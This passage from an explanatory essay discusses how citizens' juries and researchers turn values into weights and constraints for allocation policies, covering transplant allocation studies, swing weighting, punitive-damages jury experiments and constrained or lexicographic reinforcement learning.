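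In November 2025 the network's board voted to shorten journeys. According to HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*, the weight on efficiency rose from 10% to 15% and every other weight fell in proportion. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, objects that the board overruled its own lung committee, which had opposed the change unanimously because more of the sickest patients might die waiting. In a study covered by the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy, 23.9% of candidates ranked in the top ten for a set of lungs fell below tenth place under the new weights, and patients with features such as type O blood lost the most priority.

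The board and its critics disagree partly about what effects the weights will have and partly about how many deaths shorter journeys are worth. The public exercise can't help with either question, because it produced a weight for efficiency but no view on how many miles would justify a death.

### Objections to asking about outcomes

Some people care how an outcome is reached as well as what it is. American lung policy gives extra points to past organ donors. The usual reason is that society owes them something, and a table of deaths and distances would not show whether it had met that obligation. *Chain of Alignment* addresses this by also asking people for values that limit how outcomes may be achieved. That works for limits jurors can think of in advance, but a juror might discover an objection only when considering a particular patient whom the best policy would pass over. Organisers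 therefore have reason to show jurors single cases as prompts, even if they never fit a formula to the answers.

Experts who are asked only to make predictions still end up making some value judgements. The lung committee had to decide how quickly points for urgency should rise as a patient's time runs out. Miller and Alcorn explain that losing a day takes away 25% of the time left to someone who can wait four days, but only 1% for someone who can wait 100. The committee therefore gave more points per day to people with little time left, but it counted every additional day of survival after a transplant equally. Both choices are about fairness, although the policy expresses them as the shapes of two curves. The committee also switched from measuring one year of survival to five, partly because participants had complained that one year was too short, with one writing, "My vote would be different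 for longer-term outcomes."

A jury could make these choices itself if experts explained them. Asking experts narrow questions also helps. In the *Chain of Alignment* experiment, mental health professionals' personal support for a rule had a correlation of −0.17 with whether the rule helped identify good replies. Their estimates of the rule's effect on each objective were a better guide, with a correlation of 0.23. Both correlations are weak and come from a small set of rules. Experts will still make mistakes, as they did with blood type O, but if the jury's values are recorded separately, someone can correct the experts' forecast without calling the jury back.

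A more practical worry is that few people have settled views on aggregate statistics, or have ever wondered how many miles of travel are worth a death. In the heart transplant study, formulas fitted to people's choices between sets of outcomes matched only about 76% of their later choices, when the researchers allowed no margin for error. Choosing between Ruth and Sam feels easier, but people may still choose without much thought. Jurors have days to learn what the numbers mean and can hear from the patients they describe. That might make their answers more consistent, but neither the lung exercise nor the heart study involved a jury, so neither tested this.

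The hardest objection to answer is that whoever writes the list of outcomes has already made a value judgement. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) develops this objection using the example of San Francisco's schools. From 2011, families ranked the city's schools and an algorithm tried to give each child a place high on the family's list. The district wanted diverse classrooms and fair access to good schools, but segregation got worse, and in 2018 the district voted to redesign the system.

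Every family could rank any of the 72 elementary schools, but a parent without a car or a convenient school bus could not realistically choose most of them. An advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which parents could not ask for by ranking existing schools. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, note that technical experts often fix the options before collecting preferences, and that critics call choosing from such a list "pseudo-participation".

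Part of this criticism supports asking about outcomes. Robertson and Salehi point out that the city's schools would have stayed segregated even if every child had got their first choice. Asking families about the mix of pupils across the district would have shown them that result, but asking them to rank schools for one child did not. Predicted outcomes had already helped officials in 2014 to assess a proposal to give local children more priority. A doctoral student's simulations showed that it would make access less fair, and the district rejected it.

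Asking about outcomes still limits participants to the outcomes on the list. One participant in the lung exercise moderately favoured urgency over survival after a transplant, but objected to the comparison because they thought what mattered was how much longer a patient would live with new lungs than without them. The exercise didn't include that option, and it also left out quality of life. At a committee meeting recorded by OPTN (2020), someone explained that quality of life was hard to predict from the data the network collected.

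Robertson and Salehi recommend that communities deliberate about which factors people can weigh. A jury could do this on its first day, before seeing a list of factors. Jurors would probably ask for things that nobody measures, such as whether patients can climb stairs a year after the operation. The organisers would then have to start collecting the data, accept a rough substitute, or tell the jurors that the formula will leave out something they care about.

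## Turning trade-offs into weights

Once a jury has said which outcomes matter, someone has to work out how much each one counts. The usual tool is a linear objective, which multiplies a policy's result on each goal by a weight and adds up the products:

score = weight 1 × scaled result 1 + weight 2 × scaled result 2 + …

Scaling turns each result into a number from 0 (the worst end of its range) to 1 (the best end), so that years, percentages and miles can go into the same sum. The weights add up to 1.

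### What a weighted sum assumes

Suppose a transplant system has two goals. Life years gained per donor organ can range from 4 to 10, and the share of waiting patients who survive a year can range from 50% to 90%. A juror values 2 more life years and 10 more percentage points of survival equally. Two years are a third of the life-year range and 10 points are a quarter of the survival range, so a third of the weight on life years must equal a quarter of the weight on survival. If the weights sum to 1, they are about 0.43 for life years and 0.57 for survival.

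The formula assumes that this trade-off is constant, so a life year is worth 5 points of survival whether survival is 55% or 85%. It can't represent the preferences of a juror who badly wants to lift survival out of the fifties but cares little about going from 80% to 90%.

It also assumes that the goals don't interact. If a third goal were the number of transplants, its value could not depend on how long patients live afterwards, though a juror might reasonably think it should. No weight can express a limit that a juror would never cross.

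Researchers accept these assumptions largely because people would otherwise have to answer too many questions. Zilberstein and colleagues, whose heart transplant study is the fullest test of the method, prove that if we assume only that more of a good thing is never worse, the number of comparisons needed to find the best outcome for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of goals. With a linear objective, the number of comparisons per person need only grow slightly faster than the number of goals.

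### Why a weight needs a range

If the survival scale instead runs from 0% to 100%, ten points are only a tenth of the range, and the same juror's weights become 0.23 for life years and 0.77 for survival. The juror still values a life year at 5 points of survival, and the new weights rank every pair of policies exactly as the old ones did. Survival has a larger weight only because that weight now covers a change of 100 points instead of 40.

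The danger is that someone will use weights from one scale on another. Suppose policy P gains 7 life years with 70% survival, and policy Q gains 6 with 80%.

| Weights (life years, survival) | Survival scale | Score of P | Score of Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43, 0.57 | 50% to 90% | 0.50 | 0.57 | Q |
| 0.23, 0.77 | 0% to 100% | 0.65 | 0.69 | Q |
| 0.43, 0.57 | 0% to 100% | 0.61 | 0.60 | P |

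The juror should prefer Q, which gives up one life year for 10 points of survival, twice what the juror requires in exchange. In the last row, the old weights on the new scale make a life year worth 12.5 points, so P scores higher. Nobody could spot the mistake from the weights alone. For the same reason, saying that survival is "more important" than life years means almost nothing until someone specifies how much survival and how many years.

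### Three ways to ask

The quickest method is direct rating, in which jurors score the importance of each goal from 0 to 10 or divide 100 points among the goals. The method doesn't specify how much each goal could change, so each juror has to imagine a range. Someone picturing survival rising from 0% to 100% will give it more points than someone picturing a rise from 85% to 88%, even if the two agree on every real choice. The questions in the American lung exercise had the same defect.

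In swing weighting, jurors compare the goals over the ranges on offer. The juror imagines a policy with the worst result on every goal, here 4 life years and 50% survival, and chooses which goal to raise to its best level first. Our juror would choose survival, because raising it by 40 percentage points is worth 8 life years to them and the life-year scale covers only 6. That swing scores 100. The juror then rates the other swing against it. Six life years are worth 30 percentage points of survival, three quarters of the 40 available, so that swing scores 75. Dividing each score by the total of 175 again gives weights of 0.43 for life years and 0.57 for survival. If the survival scale ran from 0% to 100%, the juror would score the life-year swing 30 instead of 75, and the weights would become 0.23 and 0.77. The weights adjust this way only if jurors pay attention to the endpoints.

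Organisers can choose sensible endpoints if they know what is achievable. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) describes a German project in which researchers interviewed eleven stakeholders about a carbon-free energy supply for a university campus. A computer model generated 691 plans that reflected the stakeholders' objectives, and the researchers evaluated them using the stakeholders' preferences. With a set of plans like this, each scale can run from the worst plan to the best.

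The third method is to ask jurors which of two complete outcomes they prefer. These pairwise questions don't require jurors to produce numbers, but each answer reveals much less than a swing weight does, so organisers need to ask many questions.

### How each answer narrows the weights

Before the first question, the weight on life years could be anything from 0 to 1. A well-chosen question cuts that range in half. On the original scales, our juror would answer as follows:

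| Policy A | Policy B | Choice | Possible weight on life years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years, 60% | 5 years, 80% | B | 0 to 0.5 |
| 9 years, 60% | 4.5 years, 70% | A | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 8 years, 60% | 5 years, 72% | A | 0.375 to 0.5 |

In the first question, A is better by half the life-year range and B is better by half the survival range, so choosing B means survival has the larger weight. Seven more questions of this kind would narrow the range of possible weights to about a thousandth of its original width. With six goals, the possible weights form a five-dimensional shape, and each answer rules out the weights on one side of a cut through it.

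The method has no way to correct a mistaken answer. If our juror had clicked A in the first row by accident, the program would have discarded every weight below 0.5, including the true one, and no later answer could have restored it.

The Bradley–Terry model, which the Habermas Machine used to learn from rankings, avoids this by treating answers as evidence instead of proof. For a linear objective it becomes:

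probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (score of A − score of B)))

Here *k* measures how consistently a juror follows their own weights. If *k* is 0, the juror chooses at random, and if it is very large, the juror nearly always picks the option with the higher score. If *k* is 20, a juror whose weight on life years is 0.43 would give the answers in the table with probabilities of 81%, 97% and 70%, so the probability of giving all three is 55%. For a juror with a weight of 0.6, it is only 12%. The answers therefore favour 0.43 without ruling out 0.6, and later answers can correct for a mistaken one.

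Researchers should fit the model to each juror separately. If half the jury always chooses A and the other half always chooses B, the pooled answers look the same as those of a jury whose members are all undecided.

The questions also have to separate goals that tend to go together. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) model a person's values as a weighted sum of rewards and try to learn the weights from behaviour and comparisons. One of their simulated tests, about choosing routes through Shanghai, was harder because the values were correlated. If every fast route were also cheap, someone who wanted speed and someone who wanted to save money would choose the same route. Organisers who write their own questions can break the correlation by inventing a fast, expensive route.

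### Six goals for heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues used invented outcomes of this kind to find out how people trade off six goals for the American heart transplant system. Each question described two sets of outcomes, and participants could choose one or say they were too close to call. In one question, the first set had 0.7 more life years per donor and 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year than the second, but 95 fewer transplants within a year of listing and worse access for patients from poor communities.

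The program chose its questions in two phases. In the first, each of up to 30 questions cut the range of possible weights near its centre, in the direction where the weights were most uncertain. If the result wasn't precise enough, the program took a grid of millions of candidate outcomes, asked the participant to sort small samples through more pairwise questions, and deleted every candidate the answers ruled out. This second phase guarantees a result within a chosen distance of the person's true weights, but only if every answer is consistent with those weights. The program tolerates small mistakes, but when simulated participants made large ones, the error in the weights approached 0.35, against a target of 0.05. The error was even larger for a rival method that needed about as few questions.

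Twenty-six people finished, answering between 17 and 74 questions each, with an average of 40. The table gives their average weights and the range of each scale. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how large a change in each goal would be worth one more life year per donor.

| Goal | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Worth one life year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 5 to 22 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 1 year |
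| One-year survival without a transplant | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 4 points |
| Patients transplanted within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 11 points |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 15 points |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 13 points |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0 to 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 540 miles |

Jurors can question the last column much more easily than the weights. A juror may have no opinion on whether distance should have a weight of 0.04, but could say whether it is worth sending every heart 540 miles further to gain one life year per donor.

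Some of the goals also overlap. A heart lasts less than four hours outside the body, so a long journey raises the risk that the organ will fail or go to waste. A participant who dislikes long journeys for that reason is worried about lost life years, so a separate weight on miles may count the same harm twice.

People disagreed a lot about the weights, which the averages don't show. For hard-to-match patients, the standard deviation of the weights is larger than the mean, which suggests that a few people gave this goal a lot of weight and most gave it very little. The researchers averaged the weights, which is one of several ways to combine them.

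To test the results, each participant answered ten more randomly chosen questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% excluding those that participants had called too close to decide. Guessing between two options would get half right. Accuracy rises to 91.2% if a prediction counts as correct whenever the option a person chose scored no more than 0.1 below the other.

These errors could mean that people were careless or that a weighted sum is the wrong formula. To investigate, the researchers tested three language models, which could in principle detect thresholds and interactions that a weighted sum can't express. They gave the models the earlier answers and explanations of the 13 people who had explained at least one choice. The weighted sum predicted 82.3% of these people's test answers. The language models predicted between 64.6% and 73.1% without the fitted weights,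 and at best 79.2% with them.

This weakly supports the linear formula. The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers out of 130, and two of the three models were small. A stronger model might find a pattern these missed.

### What the optimised policy achieved

The researchers then used the average weights to design a policy. Using records of real patients and donors from the first three months of 2019, they worked out the best possible allocation with hindsight and trained a neural network to imitate it without information about the future. They tested this policy in a simulation of the rest of that year. For comparison, they also simulated the current American rules, a "greedy" policy that gives each heart to whoever is expected to gain the most life years, and an allocation with perfect foresight.

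| | Current rules | Greedy | Optimised | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained from each heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Patients transplanted within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
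| Miles per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy reaches 95% of the best possible score and the current rules reach 66%. But the greedy policy, which doesn't use anyone's weights, already reaches 92%. The weights did change who gets a heart. Compared with the greedy policy, the optimised one yields 0.11 fewer life years per donor but raises the transplant rate by 5.4 points for patients from poor communities and 3.3 points for hard-to-match patients. A jury could judge whether that is a good exchange.

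About nine tenths of the improvement over the current rules comes from life years, which are statistical estimates of how long each patient would live with and without a new heart. Choosing patients with the highest estimated benefit will tend to favour those whose benefit the models have overestimated, so the real gain could be smaller.

The ratios of 0.66 and 0.95 also depend on where the scales start. Survival without a transplant is about 87% under every policy, which adds roughly 0.21 to every score. If that scale started at 87% instead of 50%, and every trade-off stayed the same, the current rules would reach 39% of the best score and the optimised policy 90%. The optimised policy closes 84% of the gap between the current rules and perfect foresight, and the greedy policy closes 77%. These two percentages don't depend on where the scales start.

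The assumption of constant trade-offs matters here too, because the policy is best for these participants only if they would make the same trade-offs at levels they may rarely have considered. The sample screen compared survival rates of 53.5% and 67.4%, both far below any rate in the simulation, and the current rules gain fewer life years than the lowest value on the scale.

A more basic problem is that the researchers judged the policy by the function they had trained it to maximise. A high score shows that the optimiser worked, but not that participants would like the result. The fitted weights mispredicted about a quarter of the test answers, and the optimised policy scores only 0.011 higher than the greedy one. The margin of error that raised the accuracy to 91.2% is nine times as large as that difference. Showing participants the two policies side by side would have been a more direct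 test.

The participants were also unlike a citizens' jury. They came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. Another 22 people gave up after an average of eight questions, so the results leave out nearly half of those who started. None of the participants heard from patients or surgeons, or discussed the choices with anyone else.

### Shared outrage, erratic awards

Courts have long asked juries to turn moral judgements into numbers. In many American civil cases, a jury can punish a defendant by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim. These awards can be very inconsistent. Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages* describes two identical cases against the carmaker BMW, argued in the same Alabama court before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

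These juries might have disagreed about how badly BMW had behaved, or they might have agreed about that but chosen different sums. To find out which was more likely in such cases, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. Some rated how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was, some rated how severe the punishment should be, and others chose a sum to award. Participants substantially agreed on both ratings, but the awards were much more erratic.

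*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) gives a less technical account of the experiment, which involved 899 people. The researchers combined individual answers into imaginary juries and found that all-white, all-black, all-rich, all-poor, all-male and all-female juries would rank the cases similarly. The agreement broke down when people had to express their outrage in dollars.

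The explanation comes from research on perception. If people can rate the loudness of sounds with any numbers they like, one person may use 1 to 10 and another 50 to 5,000, although they hear the same thing. Their numbers become much more alike if the experimenter supplies a reference, called a modulus, such as "this tone is a 10". The law gives jurors no modulus for dollar amounts, which have a minimum of zero but no maximum.

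Nobody in this experiment had deliberated, so discussion might still have brought the awards closer together. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested this with 3,048 residents of Phoenix, Arizona, in 509 mock juries, nearly all of six people. Each person watched a video about one of 15 injury cases and privately recorded a judgement. The jury then had 30 minutes to agree unanimously. Every jury did this twice, once for a punishment rating from 0 to 8 and once for a sum of money. The results come from the 401 juries that reached both verdicts.

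| Cases | Rating, individuals | Rating, juries | Typical award, individuals | Typical award, juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the highest awards | 5.06 | 5.36 | $750,000 | $3,700,000 |
| Middle five | 4.41 | 4.81 | $380,000 | $800,000 |
| Five with the lowest awards | 1.84 | 1.54 | $25,000 | $30,000 |

Discussion made the ratings slightly more extreme in both directions, but it multiplied the typical dollar award in the most serious cases by five. In about a fifth of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had written down beforehand.

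The researchers also tested how well juries agreed with one another by repeatedly drawing one jury's verdict for each of the 15 cases and correlating one set of verdicts with another. The correlation was 0.69 for ratings but 0.24 for dollars. Even juries that chose the same rating awarded very different amounts. Among the 90 juries that chose a rating of 4, a tenth awarded $200,000 or less and a tenth $5 million or more.

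Schkade and colleagues found that awards varied more after discussion, mainly because they were higher, and people's answers on an open-ended scale spread out as the average rises. They also accept that without an independent theory of the right award, nobody can rule out that the higher awards were better. The study therefore doesn't show that discussion made the jurors irrational.

The correlation of 0.24 may also exaggerate the disorder, because a few enormous awards strongly affect it. Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge that real awards look fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, where going from $1 million to $10 million is as big a step as going from $100,000 to $1 million. They reply that defendants pay in dollars. Exxon, which had an interest in limiting such awards, funded both experiments, though the researchers state that the conclusions are their own.

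### Asking a citizens' jury for numbers

An organiser could easily recreate the dollar problem by asking "How many town patients is one valley patient worth?", because the answer scale has a minimum of zero, no maximum and no modulus. Jurors who feel the same about the valley might answer 2, 5 or 50, and if the organiser averages the answers, the person who said 50 largely decides where the clinic goes. Swing weighting is safer because the largest swing is set at 100, which gives jurors both a modulus and a maximum. Pairwise questions are safer still, since jurors only have to say which plan they prefer.

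A rating scale has a maximum too, but the mock juries' agreement on ratings is less useful than it looks, because a court can't work out how much to charge from a 4, which meant "substantial" punishment. Sunstein and colleagues suggest letting jurors rate a case or rank it among reference cases, and converting the answer into dollars with a formula based on data from the whole population. This would make awards more consistent, but the formula would then determine the trade-off between outrage and money. The British juries' ratings of explanations left a similar gap, so an organiser who wants weights has to ask jurors what they would give up.

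The mock juries also give organisers a reason to collect jurors' answers privately before and after discussion. If a jury must agree on a single number, that number may be more extreme than any juror's own view, and organisers need the earlier answers to detect this. With both sets, they can check whether jurors choose differently between policies after discussion or only use bigger numbers.

These lessons come from experiments in which strangers talked for half an hour about punishing a company. Jurors who spend four days on a question might polarise less or more. Participants also did not choose between packages of outcomes, so we do not know whether discussion would push those choices to extremes in the same way.

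### When reasons and choices conflict

Jurors also give reasons for their choices, and those reasons may not match the weights that the choices imply. Suppose someone supports a subsidy for solar panels. A researcher who regards the subsidy as an environmental policy would conclude that this person values sustainability, but the person's explanation might mention only lower bills.

In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) studied such conflicts in a survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The survey's 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one choice. Annotators had labelled the values in each explanation, such as cost-effectiveness, protecting the landscape or letting residents decide for themselves. The researchers used the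 points and labels to estimate how each person would rank five values.

Their simplest method used only the points. It gave each value the points of every policy it was relevant to, according to the researchers' table. Because the table listed cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, that value received all 100 points and came first for every participant, regardless of their preferences.

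A second method counted how often each person mentioned a value. Other methods combined people's choices with their explanations and gave priority to the explanations when the two conflicted. For example, if someone mentioned cooperation but not cost when explaining a choice, the method could stop counting cost as relevant to that policy for that person. This draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when you deliberate, so a person's values should show up in the reasons they give.

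Two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the best combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the method that used only the points. However, they agreed on just 45% of the comparisons they both made, and nobody asked the participants which ranking was right. The evaluators had also read the explanations, which favours methods that use them, and counting mentions alone did almost as well as the combined method.

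Giving priority to explanations could also be a mistake. People may mention the reason that sounds best, or leave out one that seems too obvious. A conflict can also arise because the researcher misread the explanation, because the participant expects the policy to have different effects, or because people don't always act on their values. Each cause calls for a different correction, but a formula that always gives priority to one source applies the same correction to all of them.

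Liscio and colleagues therefore propose going back to the people whose choices conflict most with their stated reasons. In a simulation, they used those people's explanations to train a language model that labels values, but the model improved no faster than when they selected people at random. The idea may still suit a citizens' jury, which has only 20 or so members and meets for days. If a juror argued for treating the sickest patients first but made choices that gave more weight to life years, a facilitator could point this out and ask which they meant. The juror might change a choice, withdraw the argument or explain that the two are consistent because of something the list of goals leaves out.

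## Turning limits and priorities into constraints

A juror who wants the sickest patients treated "first" may mean that no gain on another goal should outweigh urgency. No weight on urgency, however large, can guarantee this, because a big enough gain on another goal can still outweigh it. Weights can't express "never" or "at least" either, and each needs its own formula.

### Never, at least, first and heavily

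| Form | What a juror might say | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | "Never cut off a home with a ventilator." | Maximise the score among plans where ventilator homes cut off = 0 |
| Threshold | "The villages must get at least 40% of the doses." | Maximise the score among plans where the villages' share ≥ 0.4 |
| Strict priority | "Save lives first, then worry about travel." | Plan A beats plan B if it has fewer deaths, or equal deaths and fewer miles |
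| Penalty | "Cutting off a home should count heavily against a plan." | Maximise score − *c* × homes cut off |

A threshold works like a hard constraint, but somebody has to choose its level. Under a strict priority, a lower goal only breaks ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words by their second letter only when the first letters match. *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) uses such an order so that no number of moderate merits can outweigh a single merit of the highest grade.

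A penalty is a negative weight. If a plan loses 50 points for cutting off a home, the software will cut one off whenever that gains more than 50 points elsewhere. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a high score on one value can in this way hide a severe violation of another.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, recommend penalties for soft preferences and constraints for requirements that nobody may trade away. One of their reasons is accountability. Anyone can check whether a system meets a stated minimum of 40%, and can see if it is lowered to 35%. Lowering a penalty from 50 to 30 also relaxes the requirement, but can look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty fits better where there is no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable.

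### A floor of 40%

Suppose a health service has 1,000 doses of a vaccine. They would prevent 10 deaths if they all went to a town, but only 6 if they all went to the surrounding villages, because more doses spoil on the way. A jury requires that the villages get at least 40%. If *s* is the villages' share:

deaths prevented = 10 × (1 − *s*) + 6 × *s* = 10 − 4*s*

The total falls as *s* rises, so the best permitted plan gives the villages exactly 40%. The town gets 600 doses, the villages get 400, and the service prevents 8.4 deaths.

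No weight makes this plan score higher than all the others. If the programmer multiplies deaths prevented in the villages by *w*, the villages get nothing when *w* is below 10/6 (about 1.67) and everything when it is above. At exactly 10/6, all splits tie with a score of 10. The mobile clinic's schedule switched just as abruptly between town and valley.

Diminishing returns would remove the switch, but a weight still wouldn't guarantee the villages at least 40%. Suppose the benefit in each place grows with the square root of its share, so that the score is 10√(1 − *s*) + *w* × 6√*s*. A weight of 1.36 gives the villages 40%. If worse roads reduce the 6 to 4, the same weight gives them only 23%, whereas the jury's floor would still give them 40%.

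A penalty that applies only to the shortfall works better. If the software subtracts *c* × (0.4 − *s*) whenever *s* is below 0.4, any *c* above 4 produces the 60/40 split. But if *c* is 3, the software will break the limit, because sending everything to the town scores 10 − 1.2, or 8.8, and the 60/40 split scores only 8.4. So the programmer needs to know roughly how much the limit lowers the score before choosing the penalty.

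### The price of a limit

In this example, each extra percentage point for the villages means 0.04 fewer deaths prevented. Economists call this the shadow price of the constraint, which is how much the best achievable score would improve if the limit were slightly looser.

The jury never chose this number, but it can discuss it. At 0.04 per point, 25 points mean one life lost for every 1,000 doses. With 100,000 doses, a single point would mean four lives lost. Jurors who see this might lower the floor, or keep it because the villages have had less care for decades. If they keep it, the programmer learns that they will accept at least this loss of life for the last point.

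A limit that doesn't change the result has a shadow price of zero. A rule that the town must get at least 30% would have no effect, because the town already gets 60%. Shadow prices usually change as a limit tightens, although that doesn't happen in this example, so jurors should see the results at several levels. A shadow price is also a prediction. If fewer doses spoil than the service expects, the shadow price falls, and jurors who lowered the floor because of the predicted price may want to raise it again.

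### A compromise that no weight selects

Weights have another limit, which appears when a compromise is worth less than a mixture of the extremes. Suppose a service can adopt only one of three plans:

| Plan | Benefit to group one | Benefit to group two | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10*w* |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 × (1 − *w*) |

Here *w* is the weight on group one and 1 − *w* is the weight on group two. At least one weight must be 0.5 or more, so either A or C always scores at least 5, and B, which scores 4, can never win. A floor of 4 for each group selects B, because A and C each leave one group with nothing.

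However, the service could toss a coin between A and C. Each group's expected benefit would then be 5, more than B gives either of them, so the coin toss has a higher expected total than B. It satisfies the floor if the floor applies to expected benefits, but always breaks it if the floor applies to what each group actually gets.

Jurors may accept a coin toss for some decisions but not others. They were themselves chosen by lottery, and may think an equal chance is fair when there is only one kidney to give. They may be less willing to gamble with a village's only source of care when another plan would give both groups something. It also matters whether the decision recurs. If the service can toss the coin every month, both groups will probably average about 5 over several years, but a group that needs help this month may get none. An organiser who asks only for "at least 4" will not find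 out whether the jurors meant an average or a guarantee each time.

### Learning under a limit

A vaccine plan involves one decision, but many systems make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the available actions, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, define the constrained version, which adds a separate running total for each limit:

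maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total *i* ≥ *bᵢ* for every limit *i*

The usual training method turns each limit into a bonus or penalty and adjusts its size during training, using a number called a Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned number that rises when the system breaks the limit and can fall when the system is well within it.

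In the vaccine example, the software would maximise deaths prevented plus the multiplier times *s*. After each round it would update the multiplier:

new multiplier = old multiplier + step × (0.4 − *s*), but never below 0

With a step of 6, training goes like this:

| Round | Multiplier | Villages' share | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 100% | 1.2 |
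| 4 | 1.2 | 0% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0% | 6.0 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 100% | 2.4 |

Round 7 repeats round 2, so the plans cycle every five rounds. The villages' share averages exactly 40% over a cycle, but the plan is wrong in every round. A smaller step would not help, because any multiplier below 4 sends everything to the town and any above 4 sends everything to the villages. At 4, which is the shadow price of 0.04 per percentage point, every split scores the same.

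Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a simple patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. With fixed rewards, it either neglects a region or stays in one forever, and with exactly the right rewards, every policy scores the same. They solve this by continuing to update the multipliers after training, while the agent is working. The multipliers then track how far each region is behind its required share of time, and the agent switches when one has waited too long. In a larger test with four regions, all 100 runs met the requirements. A vaccine service run this way would alternate between delivering to the town and delivering to the villages. The jury may not have intended this when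 it asked for 40%.

This matters when a developer has to release one finished system, as Lu and colleagues explain. The standard guarantees apply to a random mixture of all the policies produced during training, and any one of those policies may break the limit badly. In practice developers release the last one, to which the guarantees don't apply. To address this, they add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, a method called the augmented Lagrangian. In the vaccine example, this turns the tie at a multiplier of 4 into a single peak at 40%. Lu and colleagues prove that in simpler settings the final policy comes close to the best permitted one, and in simulated control tasks their method performed about as well as established ones.

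Adjusting a multiplier can also be easier than guessing a fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one category had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties across a very wide range, and none came within a percentage point of the target. An adjustable multiplier came that close for 15 of 20 step sizes, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked. The comparison is still useful because a bad penalty changes the problem the jury set, whereas a bad step size only makes the software worse at solving it.

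Developers use the same approach for language models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, which maximises helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a chosen threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies such a limit without retraining the model. For example, the method can generate several replies and choose between them using one calibrated multiplier to weigh helpfulness against harm.

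### Learning what comes first

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues built systems that pursue goals in strict order of priority. One version estimates how well each action serves the top goal, discards any that fall short of the best by more than a small tolerance, and then compares the rest on the next goal.

The tolerance is necessary because two estimates are almost never exactly equal. Suppose plan A would lead to 20.0 deaths and 500 miles of travel per organ, plan B to 20.1 deaths and 200 miles, and plan C to 24 deaths and 50 miles. With a tolerance of zero, A wins because of a tenth of a death that may only be forecast error. With a tolerance of 0.5, B wins, and with a tolerance of 5, C does. The tolerance therefore determines how large a difference in deaths counts as a tie, and a jury that says "lives first" should set it.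 The main convergence proof for these systems requires a tolerance smaller than any real difference between actions, but a developer generally can't know in advance how small those differences are.

"As safe as possible" is also a different instruction from "safe enough". A threshold lets the system pursue other goals once it reaches the required level, while a strict (lexicographic) priority keeps it working on safety as long as it can improve. A strict priority can be set without knowing beforehand what level is achievable. But in one of Skalse and colleagues' tests, where an agent crossed a grid with unsafe squares, the safest lexicographic system earned no reward. Two other lexicographic systems were about as safe as most of the competing methods and earned the most reward.

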